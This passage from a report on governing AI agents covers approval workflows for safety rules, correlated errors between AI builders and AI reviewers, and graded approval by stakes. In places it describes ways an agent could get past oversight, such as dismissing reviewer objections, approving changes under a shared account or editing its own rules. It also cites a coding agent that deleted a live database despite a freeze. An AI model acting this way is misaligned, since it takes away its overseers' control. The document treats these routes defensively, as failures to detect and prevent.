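An approval record can look complete even when the approval process has failed. By default, GitHub exempts administrators from branch protection, and GitHub's *Bypass branch protections with a new permission* (2022) describes how a company can exempt other roles too. A separate setting removes these exemptions, and the retailer should turn it on. GitHub also lets anyone with write access dismiss a reviewer's objection if the reviewer is unavailable, unless the company restricts this. An agent with write access could therefore dismiss an objection, so the retailer should name the few people who may do so.

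The list of owners can also fail quietly. GitHub skips any line that contains a syntax error and assigns no owner if the person named lacks access to the repository. A typo or a change of account by the head of payments could leave the rules file without its required reviewer.

The version history records which account approved a change, but not who was using it. If the agent and the reviewer share an account, the agent may be able to approve changes in the reviewer's name.

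| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator overrides the protections | A commit on the main branch without an approved pull request | Apply the protections to administrators and alert the approvers when anyone changes the settings |
| The agent and the reviewer share an account | Approvals within seconds, or while the reviewer is on holiday | Give each its own account, and keep the reviewer's key on a device the agent cannot use |
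| The agent can write to the stored rules | Edits from the agent's account or from one of its tools | Move the rules to a place the agent can only read |
| The running configuration differs from the approved one | The gate reports a hash that nobody signed | Compare the two automatically and alert the approvers to any difference |
| The rules file has no valid owner | GitHub requests no review when someone proposes a change | Correct the list of owners and test it with a harmless proposal |
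| A check reports problems but blocks nothing | Merges that follow a failed check | Make the check a condition of merging and accept its result only from the expected program |

To compare the hashes, the retailer should have a separate program read the hash from the gate and send the result straight to the head of payments and the security engineer, rather than rely on the agent's own report.

A tester can also check the arrangement with a harmless change that nobody has approved, such as an extra blank line in the rules file. The tester tries to merge the change without review, then to merge it from an administrator's account, and finally to place the altered file directly on the gate's server. GitHub should reject the first two attempts and the gate should reject the third. The tester should also try to restore version 7, which only the version check can stop because its signatures are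 valid.

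## Measuring independence, and whether another AI may approve

A version history can show that two accounts approved a refund limit, but the second approval adds little protection if both reviewers miss the same faults. Engineers have long tried to prevent this by separating the people who check a system from the people who build it. AI makes that separation harder to verify, because the drafter of a rule and its reviewer may both rely on the same language model.

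### The three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012

IEEE 1012 (2024), the verification standard of the engineering association IEEE, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Sion and April have adapted all three to AI agents.

| Kind | A human verifier | An AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Did not build the system and forms their own understanding of it | Does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may run on a different model |
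| Managerial | Decides what to examine, how and when | The builder's control loop cannot start, configure or stop it |
| Financial | Has a budget the developer does not control | Has no goal that depends on the builder's success |

Sion and April rename the last kind "incentive independence". A program needs no salary, but if its developers reward it whenever a release goes ahead, it has the same incentive as the builder.

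The US National Academies describe independence as a verifier's freedom to work without interference. That freedom lets a verifier disagree with the builder, but it doesn't make the verifier more likely to notice what the builder overlooked. For example, an outside firm that reviews the retailer's draft invariants may have its own owners, staff and budget. But if it reviews them with the same AI model the retailer used to draft them, both may miss the same problems.

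Changing the vendor removes only part of the overlap. Ghanem lists six things that a builder and a reviewer may share: training data, the model's ancestry, the training procedure, the surrounding software and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Models from two vendors have usually learned from much of the same public text. If both judge a draft against a refund policy that omits vouchers, both may miss the omission.

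### How faults escape

Ghanem uses a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. For each case x, let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw and t(x) the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two events are independent in each case, the flaw escapes with probability b(x)t(x). The overall escape probability is the average of that product across all cases.

To see how this differs from the product of the averages, write each chance as its average plus a deviation:

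b(x) = E[b] + β(x)  and  t(x) = E[t] + τ(x)

Multiplying them gives four terms. Two contain a single deviation, and these disappear on averaging because deviations from an average sum to zero. The other two remain:

P_esc = E[b] E[t] + E[βτ] = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the builder and the reviewer tend to do badly on the same cases.

For example, half of a retailer's drafting tasks are easy and half are hard. The drafting AI makes a mistake in 2 percent of the easy ones and 18 percent of the hard ones. The reviewer misses 5 percent of mistakes in the easy drafts and 35 percent in the hard ones. On average, the drafter errs 10 percent of the time and the reviewer misses 20 percent, so one might expect 2 percent of drafts to get through with a mistake. The true figure is

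(0.02 × 0.05 + 0.18 × 0.35) / 2 = 0.032

or 3.2 percent. The extra 1.2 points are the covariance, and they arise even though neither party copied the other. A shared model can make matters worse, because a mistake that the model tends to write may also look normal to it when it reviews.

### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio compares the observed escape rate with the rate that independence would predict:

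ρ = P_esc / (P_emit × P_miss)

P_emit is the share of the builder's work that is flawed. P_miss is the share of flaws the reviewer misses when someone other than the builder planted them. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the builder and reviewer fail together. The ratio can fall below 1 if the reviewer is unusually good at catching this builder's mistakes.

Suppose an AI completes 1,000 drafting tasks and 100 of the drafts are flawed. The reviewer misses 20 percent of independently planted flaws, so it should miss about 20 of the 100. It actually misses 50, which is 5 percent of all the drafts:

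ρ = 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.20) = 2.5

Dividing the two miss rates, 50 percent by 20 percent, gives the same answer.

The ratio measures independence, not skill, so a reviewer that misses every flaw scores a perfect 1. The ratio also cannot exceed 1/P_miss, so a reviewer that misses 80 percent of planted flaws can never score above 1.25, however closely its errors match the builder's. An approver should therefore always see the miss rate next to the ratio.

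Small samples also make the ratio imprecise. If the 20 percent comes from 100 planted flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.6 to 3.9. If it comes from only ten, the interval runs from 0.7 to 8.8, so the reviewer might be independent.

Someone also has to find the builder's 100 flaws by other means, such as expert review, automated tests or later failures. If a related model searches for them, it may overlook the same flaws as the reviewer, and the ratio will look better than it should. The planted flaws should be about as hard to spot as real ones. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault, repeating the measurement whenever either model changes, and keeping the test cases secret. The article proposes this method but reports no measurements of its own.

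### Programs that fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known evidence that separate builders make the same mistakes. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program for the same missile-defence specification without communicating, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

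*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the agent tool often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

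Much of this came from one error in geometry. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle through all three, which can be larger. Other failures arose where the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting had largely removed the unusual errors and left the shared ones. A panel of AI reviewers may behave the same way, voting unanimously to approve when all its members have missed the same fault.

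*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was 24 percent. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on how similar the failures were, so telling a second copy of a model to think unconventionally is probably a poor substitute for using a different model. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as extreme values, which are often the cases a safety invariant exists to cover.

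Copies of one model add very little to a panel. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of separate runs of the same model, across four families of models, and found an average correlation of 0.679. At that correlation r, ten copies are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, by the standard formula for N equally correlated reviewers:

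N / (1 + (N − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4

A prediction market of ten agents that all ran on the same model was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single agent (70.2 percent).

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random.

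Other studies complicate this. In the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues used, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some of it reversed. But Jo and colleagues also found that this correction can hide real similarity. If every model in a sample shares a blind spot, the analysis may classify the affected questions as hard.

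Forecasting studies have a related problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every good forecaster.

A fault that gets past both reviewers does the same harm whatever the cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. A different kind of reviewer may help if the two models share a habit from training, but if the draft is hard for everyone, it is better to simplify the rule or break it into cases. These studies mostly cover models well behind the best of late 2026, and they don't agree on the trend, so the retailer should measure the two models it plans to use.

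### AI judges and familiar work

An AI judge may also favour work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models preferred their own writing, and extend the finding to similar models. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without giving them the correct answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own. After they accounted for the judged models' accuracy, the effect was weaker but still present. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent against 41 percent.

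Kim and colleagues explain part of this without assuming that judges prefer familiar work. A judge that has the wrong answer to a question will mark that answer correct when another model gives it, and will mark down a better model that gets the question right. An AI approver weaker than the drafter could therefore reject sound rules because it doesn't understand them, and pass mistakes it would have made itself.

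### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April tested whether an AI verifier finds faults that the builder's own tests miss. They used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves and had two outside models write the others. Each service had a specification with ten requirements, and they planted 46 faults across the three services. Each fault was a small change to a correct program, and a basic set of tests would not detect the change.

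The builder, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote each service and tests for it. A verifier then wrote further tests in a fresh context, without having seen the builder's conversation or tests. In the main arrangement, the verifier first worked from the specification alone. It then saw the program and the faulty variants that its tests had missed, and could add more tests. Sion and April ran everything five times for each service.

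| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Its own work | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | The specification | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | The specification and the program | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context | The specification first, then the program | 95.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fresh context | The specification first, then the program | 85.1% |

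Sion and April had registered two comparisons in advance. In the first, the same model in a fresh context detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, the builder's tests detected one more often, and the other 34 tied. If neither side had an advantage, a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 would occur with probability

2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006

In the second comparison, the same-model verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults, worse on none and equally well on 33. The p-value, corrected for two comparisons, was 0.0005.

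The difference came from subtle faults. In the documents service, for example, a payment key had to belong to a user rather than a single login session. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. Over five runs with two faults of this kind, the builder's tests detected none of the ten cases, while the fresh verifier detected six.

The experiment provides only limited support for the conclusion that a fresh context matters more than a different model. The 95.4 percent arrangement also had the faulty variants and used about 126,000 extra tokens (units of text), compared with 70,000 for GPT-5.5. The 90.6 percent result is a cleaner estimate of what a fresh reading adds, though that arrangement also used extra computing. Because the experiment included only one model from another company, it can't separate the effect of changing provider from that of the model's ability. The advantage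 of a fresh context also came from only two of the three services. On the equipment-loans service, the builder's tests and the same model in a fresh context did equally well.

Sion and April's own testing software also counted certain valid tests as failures because it could not run them. After they corrected the scoring, the first comparison was 11 to 0 and the second 10 to 0. But even after the correction, requiring programs to pass every one of the verifier's tests before release would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases under the main arrangement.

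More importantly, all the builder's final programs were correct, so the experiment measured how many planted faults the verifier missed, but not whether it would miss the builder's own mistakes. The results therefore can't provide a coincident-failure ratio, which could be high even if the verifier catches most planted faults.

The verifiers looked for faults in programs and did not approve rules. None had to decide whether a payment key should belong to a user. They came closest when they raised questions that Sion and April had deliberately left open, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. The same-model verifier raised the empty-key question in all five runs under the main arrangement, and GPT-5.5 never did. Raising such a question helps an approver, but someone still has to answer it.

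### The case for an AI approver

An AI reviewer is fast and doesn't get tired. It can read the fortieth draft with a fresh context, whereas the head of payments may rush through it at the end of the day.

An AI reviewer can also be more consistent than human reviewers. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), of the technology company Cisco, gave people and AI models the same detailed rulebook for sorting conversations into categories of harm. For non-violent crime, three models disagreed on 84 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 301 for three human annotators. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 38 for the models and 43 for the annotators. Some annotators had relied on surface features instead of the written rules.

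That is a good argument for having an AI apply criteria that someone has already settled. The AI could check whether each draft states its limit, covers every clause of the policy and names the fields the agent can write to. But models can agree and still be wrong, especially if their errors are correlated. Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models from different vendors to find gaps in the rulebook, and leave people to decide what each category should mean.

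### The Infinity Machine

One research system already lets AI approve something that would otherwise need a person. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system in which one agent chooses an open mathematical or technical problem and writes a program to score attempted solutions. Other agents then search for a better solution than the best one on record. A badly written scorer could make a worthless result look like a discovery, so a person normally has to approve it. In the autonomous mode, three checks replace that person:

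1. A fixed program, which the agents cannot alter, runs the scorer on cases with known answers.
2. A second agent checks that the problem is still open and tries to construct invalid solutions that the scorer accepts. The fixed program tries out each one.
3. After the search, another agent writes its own checker without seeing the scorer and evaluates the best solution.

The system records its approval after the second check. The third check can expose a bad result, but it comes too late to stop the search from using a bad scorer.

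Ganesan ran this mode three times in October 2026, at a total cost of $27.42. In the first run, the second agent rejected the task because the scorer's author had cited an outdated record of 215 when someone had already reached 223. Without that check, the system would have reported an old result as a discovery.

In the second run, the checks missed a serious error. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the scorer entered the range backwards, so 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The first check confirmed the values but not that better solutions scored higher. The second agent read the range as its author had intended and reported 0.545 for the record. A later agent noticed the mismatch between 0.545 and 0.455, but not its cause. The error did no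 damage because no agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, but the system would have left such a solution out of the report.

Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on an earlier task, so a human approver might have missed it too. A simple program could have caught it by checking that 180 scored higher than 186. An exact test is better for faults of this kind than another opinion from a person or an AI.

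The Infinity Machine approves scorers for research problems, which is easier than approving safety invariants. The number of comparisons has a correct value, so the system can test a scorer on known cases. No known cases show whether a retailer should set its refund limit at 150 or 200 euros. A mistaken safety rule can also harm people who had no part in approving it, while a mistaken scorer wastes a few dollars of computing.

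### When an AI's approval should count

The main objections to an AI approver are correlated error, a preference for familiar work and the lack of accountability. Measurement, exact tests and a different kind of reviewer can reduce the first two, but not the lack of accountability, because a model cannot answer to the people who bear the consequences. A model also has no specification authority, which is the right to decide what the system ought to do.

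Ganesan's arrangement suggests one legitimate form of automatic approval. A person decided in advance which checks were enough, and the system applied that decision to each new scorer. The retailer could do the same if the head of payments first ratified the criteria and accepted responsibility for every approval made under them. The AI would then be applying her decision, and any draft that required a judgment her criteria didn't settle, such as whether to count vouchers, would have to go back to her.

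For any other new safety invariant, an AI should be able to refuse a draft but not put it into force. If a head of payments misses 37.5 percent of faulty drafts and an AI reviewer misses 50 percent, requiring both to approve lets through about 19 percent of the faulty drafts, provided their errors are independent. If the AI catches only faults that she would have caught anyway, 37.5 percent get through, the same as without the AI, provided she reads as carefully as before. She should therefore record her own verdict before she sees the AI's. If the AI could approve drafts alone, half of the faulty ones would take effect.

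## Matching the approver to the stakes

If a retailer sent every invariant to its head of payments, its board, an outside body and a panel of customers, each invariant would take months to approve and the approvers would soon stop reading them. The retailer needs a way to decide who should approve each one.

### Five questions about a rule that may be wrong

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how far a machine may carry out an action on its own:

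- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five, because an error that people can undo is only a cost.
- **Time-criticality:** how long the decision can wait, compared with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check that is independent of the machine can tell if the action was right.
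- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the inputs, or whether the action affects the protections themselves.

Ghanem lets a machine act with full autonomy only if the action is easy to undo, does little harm, can be checked independently and gives an attacker little to exploit. Sorting security alerts meets all four conditions. If nothing can verify the action, and either the consequence or the exposure is high, the machine may only give advice. These rules are better than adding the four factors into a score, because a high mark for verifiability could then cancel out a lethal consequence.

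The criteria apply to actions. Ghanem leaves every change to a specification to people, whatever the ratings, so the criteria can't determine whether an invariant needs a human approver. They can help the retailer decide how many approvers it needs and how independent they should be, if the retailer asks the five questions about the rule itself. It would assume that the rule is wrong and the agent obeys it perfectly, then ask how much harm would follow, whether anyone could undo that harm, whether there would be time to catch a single bad action, whether anything would reveal the mistake, and whether someone could exploit it. Reversibility here means undoing the harm, which can be much harder than correcting the rule. The retailer can fix a faulty data rule in minutes, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

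### The action envelope

Some actions can't wait for a person. If a thief is trying stolen passwords on thousands of accounts a minute, a security program has to slow the logins at once. Ghanem proposes an action envelope, in which an accountable person decides in advance what kinds of action the machine may take and within what limits. The machine acts immediately inside the envelope, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it. For example, the security program might be allowed to block an internet address for an hour but not to delete an account.

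People should be able to reverse every action inside the envelope within a time the organisation can tolerate. Ghanem describes a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. A stored snapshot made it possible to recover the data.

The refund limit also defines an envelope, since the agent pays up to 200 euros on an order without asking. But money sent to a fraudster is rarely recovered, so these payments don't meet the reversibility condition. The retailer could make errors reversible by holding each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it, or limit losses by capping total unreviewed payments at 20,000 euros a month.

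The bounds of an envelope are safety invariants, so someone has to ratify them, and Ghanem wants a record of who approved each widening. Ghanem also expects that auditing a sample of actions inside a good envelope will catch more errors than approving many requests one by one, though this is still a hypothesis.

### How older safety engineering grades its reviewers

Engineers who build shutdown systems, cars and aircraft already match the reviewer to the stakes. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how reliably the function must work. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapted the 1998 edition for mining machinery and left out SIL 4, for which the full standard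 requires the reviewer to be an independent organisation.

| Level | What a failure could cause | Who should assess the system |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An injury that needs no emergency treatment | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | A serious injury | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | A life-threatening injury | An independent department or a third party |

Where the table offers a choice, other factors can help decide, such as a complex or novel design, little experience with similar designs, and no service history. A new AI agent usually has all three.

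A "third party" can come from inside the company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces guidance that lets a company use its own staff as the independent organisation if they have separate management and resources. A small firm may have to hire an outsider even to get an independent person. These grades of independence therefore measure separation from the project, and a reviewer with the highest grade may still depend on the developer for a salary.

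ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has four grades of independence. At I0 the review is only recommended, but if it happens, someone other than the author must do it. I1 makes that review compulsory. An I2 reviewer comes from outside the team and has a different direct superior, and an I3 reviewer is independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority over the release. (R-BED uses the same four labels, but its I3 is an external party.)

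DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more independent checks as the consequences of failure get worse, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be further removed from the developer. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the developer, or a suitable tool, does the checking. At level D, where the effect would be minor, only 2 of the 26 objectives do.

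All three standards grade people who assess, review or verify, but none lets an assessor put a requirement into force. In The 61508 Association's guide for the process industry, *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and the plant owner remains responsible for having the assessment done.

The same guide does include a step close to ratification. Before detailed design begins, assessors should check whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient. According to the guide, specification errors caused almost half of serious incidents in the past. An approver of AI invariants can copy both this early review and the rule that higher stakes call for a more independent reviewer.

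The standards fit a payment gate better than they fit the AI agent behind it. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, says that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, partly because a trained model has no explicit specification to check. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The new edition adds requirements on independence. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* shows that the draft covers some classes of AI software, though one class must also meet extra requirements from another document. The gate is ordinary software, so the retailer can apply the older grades to it now.

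### Choosing the approvers for one invariant

1. Name the requirement owner, who answers for the rule.
2. Assume that the rule is wrong and answer the five questions with facts, such as "we could lose 60,000 euros before anyone noticed".
3. Add a technical reviewer who did not build the system.
4. Add a board if the rule protects people outside the company or protects the approval procedure itself.
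5. Add an outside body if a wrong rule could kill people, injure them or do them other grave and lasting harm, and they have no practical way to avoid the risk. Good answers to the other questions don't cancel this.
6. If the case is borderline and the system is new, choose the more independent option.
7. Keep the record where nobody bound by the rule can change it.

For the refund agent, this gives the following:

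| Invariant | Requirement owner | Technical reviewer | Board or outside body | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | Head of payments | Security engineer who did not build the agent | Neither, while the monthly cap is in force | Signed rules file |
| Customers' data | Head of customer service | The same engineer | The board, after consulting customers | Signed rules file, board minutes and the customers' published answers |
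| No write access to rules or approval accounts | Finance director | An engineer who does not administer those accounts | The board, with an outside tester | Signed rules file, with a copy of its hash held by the outside auditor |

The refund limit needs the fewest approvers because the retailer bears the loss, the monthly cap limits it, and false claims show up in the accounts. The head of payments knows those accounts. An engineer has to check the gate because fraudsters will look for gaps. A board would add delay but little knowledge, and a signed file is a sufficient record because only two people have to agree.

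A mistake in the data rule harms customers in a way nobody can undo. It may also stay hidden, because a customer who sees someone else's order may not report it. The head of customer service answers for how the retailer treats these records, and the engineer can check whether the agent keeps customers' accounts separate. The board includes a data protection lawyer and is somewhat independent of the department that wants quick replies. The published answers let customers see whether the retailer followed their advice. If the retailer sold medicines, the orders would reveal illnesses, so an outside body should also approve the rule.

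A fault in the write-access rule could disable all three. The finance director owns the rule because they already control changes to the approval arrangements. An engineer who administered the accounts would be reviewing their own work if they approved it. The board must approve the rule because it should hold even if the finance director is careless. The outside tester's only role is to verify the rule by trying to break in. If someone rewrote the record, the auditor's copy of the hash would reveal it.

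### A hospital agent that proposes drug doses

Now suppose that a hospital uses the same language model to propose drug doses, and a doctor approves each one before a nurse gives it. The retailer's approvals are no use here. *Key Institutional Considerations* makes the need for independent verification depend on the use and not on the model alone, so a model that screens job applicants may need it when the same model drafting emails does not. The hospital's three invariants are:

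1. No dose above the approved maximum for that drug and patient without a second clinician's approval.
2. No dose calculated from another patient's record.
3. No write access for the agent to its dose limits or to the accounts that approve changes to them.

Approval of the dose limit changes most. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and nurses with a named chair now owns the limit, since no single manager knows the safe range of every drug for every kind of patient. A clinical pharmacist joins the security engineer as a second technical reviewer, because a formula can be correctly coded and still use a daily dose in place of a single one, or the reverse. An outside body also has to approve the limit, because an overdose can kill and an unconscious patient can't refuse it. In the EU the agent would probably count as a medical device, so a notified body might have to assess it anyway. Each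 patient's notes should also show which version of the limits applied.

Evidence is also harder to get. A hospital can check a limit against last year's doses, as the retailer does with refunds, to see which ones it would have stopped. But the hospital can't tell from those records how the patients would have fared on lower doses.

Delays matter more in a hospital than at a retailer. During a cardiac arrest nobody can wait for a second clinician, so the committee can approve a range of standard emergency doses in advance, and the doctor decides on any dose outside that range without the agent. A limit that is too strict only annoys a retailer's customers, but it can kill a patient by delaying a drug. The outside body should therefore look for maximums that are too low as well as too high. The hospital also can't assume, as the retailer can, that it is safe to keep the old rule until someone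 decides whether to change it.

The data rule moves from customer service to the same committee, and the outside body must cover it too, because mixing up records is now a clinical danger as well as a breach of privacy. The write-access rule changes least. Its technical claim is the same, so the same kind of engineer can review it, but the medical director replaces the finance director as owner, and the outside tester must finish before the agent proposes its first dose.

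Ghanem wrote the framework for software security and warns that physical systems, where people often cannot undo an action, need a separate treatment of consequences. Step 5 of the procedure is a crude version of one.

### When an outside approver is worth paying for

For a rule whose owner bears the loss, the retailer can compare costs. The inside approvers review the draft in any case, so only the extra cost of the outsider counts. An outside approver is worth paying for if

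q × m × c × L > F + D

where q is the chance that the draft has a serious fault, m is the chance that the inside approvers miss it, c is the chance that the outsider then catches it, L is the loss if the fault stays in, F is the outsider's fee and D is the cost of the delay.

The figures that follow are invented, apart from a guide to the hours. Lundteigen writes that a functional safety assessment typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare and another day or two on site. Two people for five days is 80 hours, which at 150 euros an hour costs 12,000 euros. The review delays the launch by 15 working days, and on each of them the retailer spends 400 euros on staff who process refunds by hand, or 6,000 euros in all. Let q be 10 percent, m 40 percent and c 50 percent. The outsider then prevents the loss in 2 percent of cases, and the loss at which the outsider pays is

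L = (12,000 + 6,000) / (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50) = 900,000 euros

With the monthly cap, a faulty refund limit that went unnoticed for three months could cost at most 60,000 euros, so the outsider would save 1,200 euros on average and cost 18,000. Without the cap, the fraudsters who file 400 false claims a month could take 234,000 euros in that time, which is still too little to justify a full review but enough to justify a smaller one. If an outsider reads the draft for one day for a fee of 1,200 euros, causes no delay and catches 20 percent of the faults that insiders missed, the possible loss that justifies the review falls to 1,200 / 0.008 = 150,000 euros. A cap can therefore replace an outside approver, and is often cheaper.

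The threshold is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. If better drafting halved the number of drafts with serious faults, lowering q to 5 percent, the threshold would double to 1.8 million euros. The outsider's independence matters even more. A firm that reviewed the draft with the same AI model as the retailer might catch only 5 percent of the faults the retailer missed, which would raise the threshold to 9 million euros.

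A hospital shouldn't decide about its dose limit in this way. A retailer may risk its own money, but the hospital would be risking harm to patients who have not agreed to it.

### Understated stakes and shared blame

Graded approval gives developers a reason to understate the stakes, since a lower rating gets them a cheaper and friendlier reviewer. Sammarco and Fries have the assessor review the declared safety integrity level (SIL) at the start. But this early assessment is optional, and they make no recommendation for it at SIL 1, so a dangerous machine that its maker has declared SIL 1 could go without it. The main assessment includes another review of the level, though at SIL 1 a single independent person is enough to carry it out.

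ISO 26262 has a better safeguard. It requires I3 independence for the review of the hazard analysis that determines a system's level, whatever level the developer arrived at. The retailer can do the same by having an internal auditor check every rating, including the lowest. The auditor should look at related rules together, because a developer could split one dangerous permission into four that each seem harmless.

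Another option is to require the same independence from approvers whatever the stakes. According to ABB, an engineering company, the process industry's standard, IEC 61511, does not tie the assessor's independence to the consequences or the safety integrity level (SIL). A single requirement removes the temptation to understate the stakes, but a company then has to choose between reviewing trivial rules too much and reviewing rules that prevent deaths too little.

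Combining approvers can also leave nobody responsible. Suppose the hospital's dose limits are wrong for newborns. The pharmacist assumed that the outside body had checked the limits for newborns, the outside body had looked only at the adult wards named in its contract, and the committee signed because the other two had. The 61508 Association warns that the most serious failures tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed.

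Each invariant should therefore have one owner who is accountable for the whole rule, including anything the other reviews don't cover. Every other signatory answers a single written question, such as "Is this maximum safe for adults with poor kidney function?" The owner signs last, with a list of everything nobody has examined. This responsibility is fair only if the owner can refuse to sign or can restrict what the agent may do. If nobody can vouch for the newborn limits, the chair should approve the rule for adults only and bar the agent from proposing doses for newborns.

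## Changing or withdrawing a ratified invariant

When a retailer's head of payments approves a 200-euro refund limit in March, they judge it for the agent, staff and customers the retailer has then. By October the retailer may have replaced the model, added tools and hired new clerks. The limit may still be right, but nobody has judged it for the new conditions.

### What should reopen an approval

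Zhang and Zhang want the person who grants authority to list in advance which changes the grant can survive, a list they call a transition envelope. Any change outside it suspends the grant, even if the agent asks to do only what it could do before. The task may be the only thing that changes. A coding agent that moves from testing code to publishing it keeps the same model, tools and instructions, but its mistakes now affect other people.

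| Trigger | Example | Until the approver decides |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent | The new version drafts refunds but sends none |
| New tool | The agent gains a tool for issuing vouchers | The tool stays off |
| New stage of work | An agent that drafted refunds for staff starts to send them | It goes back to drafting |
| Incident | Fraudsters collect hundreds of refunds just below the limit | The limit drops to 50 euros |
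| Failed assumption | Several clerks turn out to share one login | Refunds above the limit wait until each clerk has an account |
| Expiry date | A year has passed since the approval | The limit drops to 50 euros, after a month's warning |

When an approval expires, the limit it set must stay in force. The head of payments allowed the agent to pay up to 200 euros without review and forbade it to pay more. Only the permission should lapse, so when she signs, she should also choose a stricter rule that takes effect at expiry. No evidence establishes how long an approval should last, but a new agent's approval should expire sooner than that of an agent with years of records.

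Some changes happen without anyone telling the approver. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a hash of its instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels the credentials. Applied literally, this would stop the refund agent after every conversation, because each conversation changes its memory. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested several approval rules on 32 cases they had written. A rule that refused every changed agent blocked all 18 harmful cases but also all 14 harmless ones.

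The retailer could leave records of single conversations out of the hash but include any instructions or skills that the agent saves for later use, since those can affect every claim. A hash can't reveal an incident or a false assumption, so the retailer also needs someone to watch a measure such as the share of claims that clerks approve within ten seconds.

### Soni's rule

It would save approvers time if some changes did not need their approval. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni) lets a system tighten its own policy but requires a human to merge any change that loosens it, so an unattended system can only become more cautious.

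The proposer doesn't decide which kind of change it is making. A fixed program compares the old and new policies. Policy A is at least as strict as policy B if

allowed(A) ⊆ allowed(B)

meaning that B allows everything A allows. Some changes are neither tighter nor looser overall. A policy that raises the limit on card refunds and bans vouchers allows some new actions and forbids some old ones. Zhang and Zhang require the same evidence for such a mixed change as for an expansion, and the retailer should likewise treat it as a loosening.

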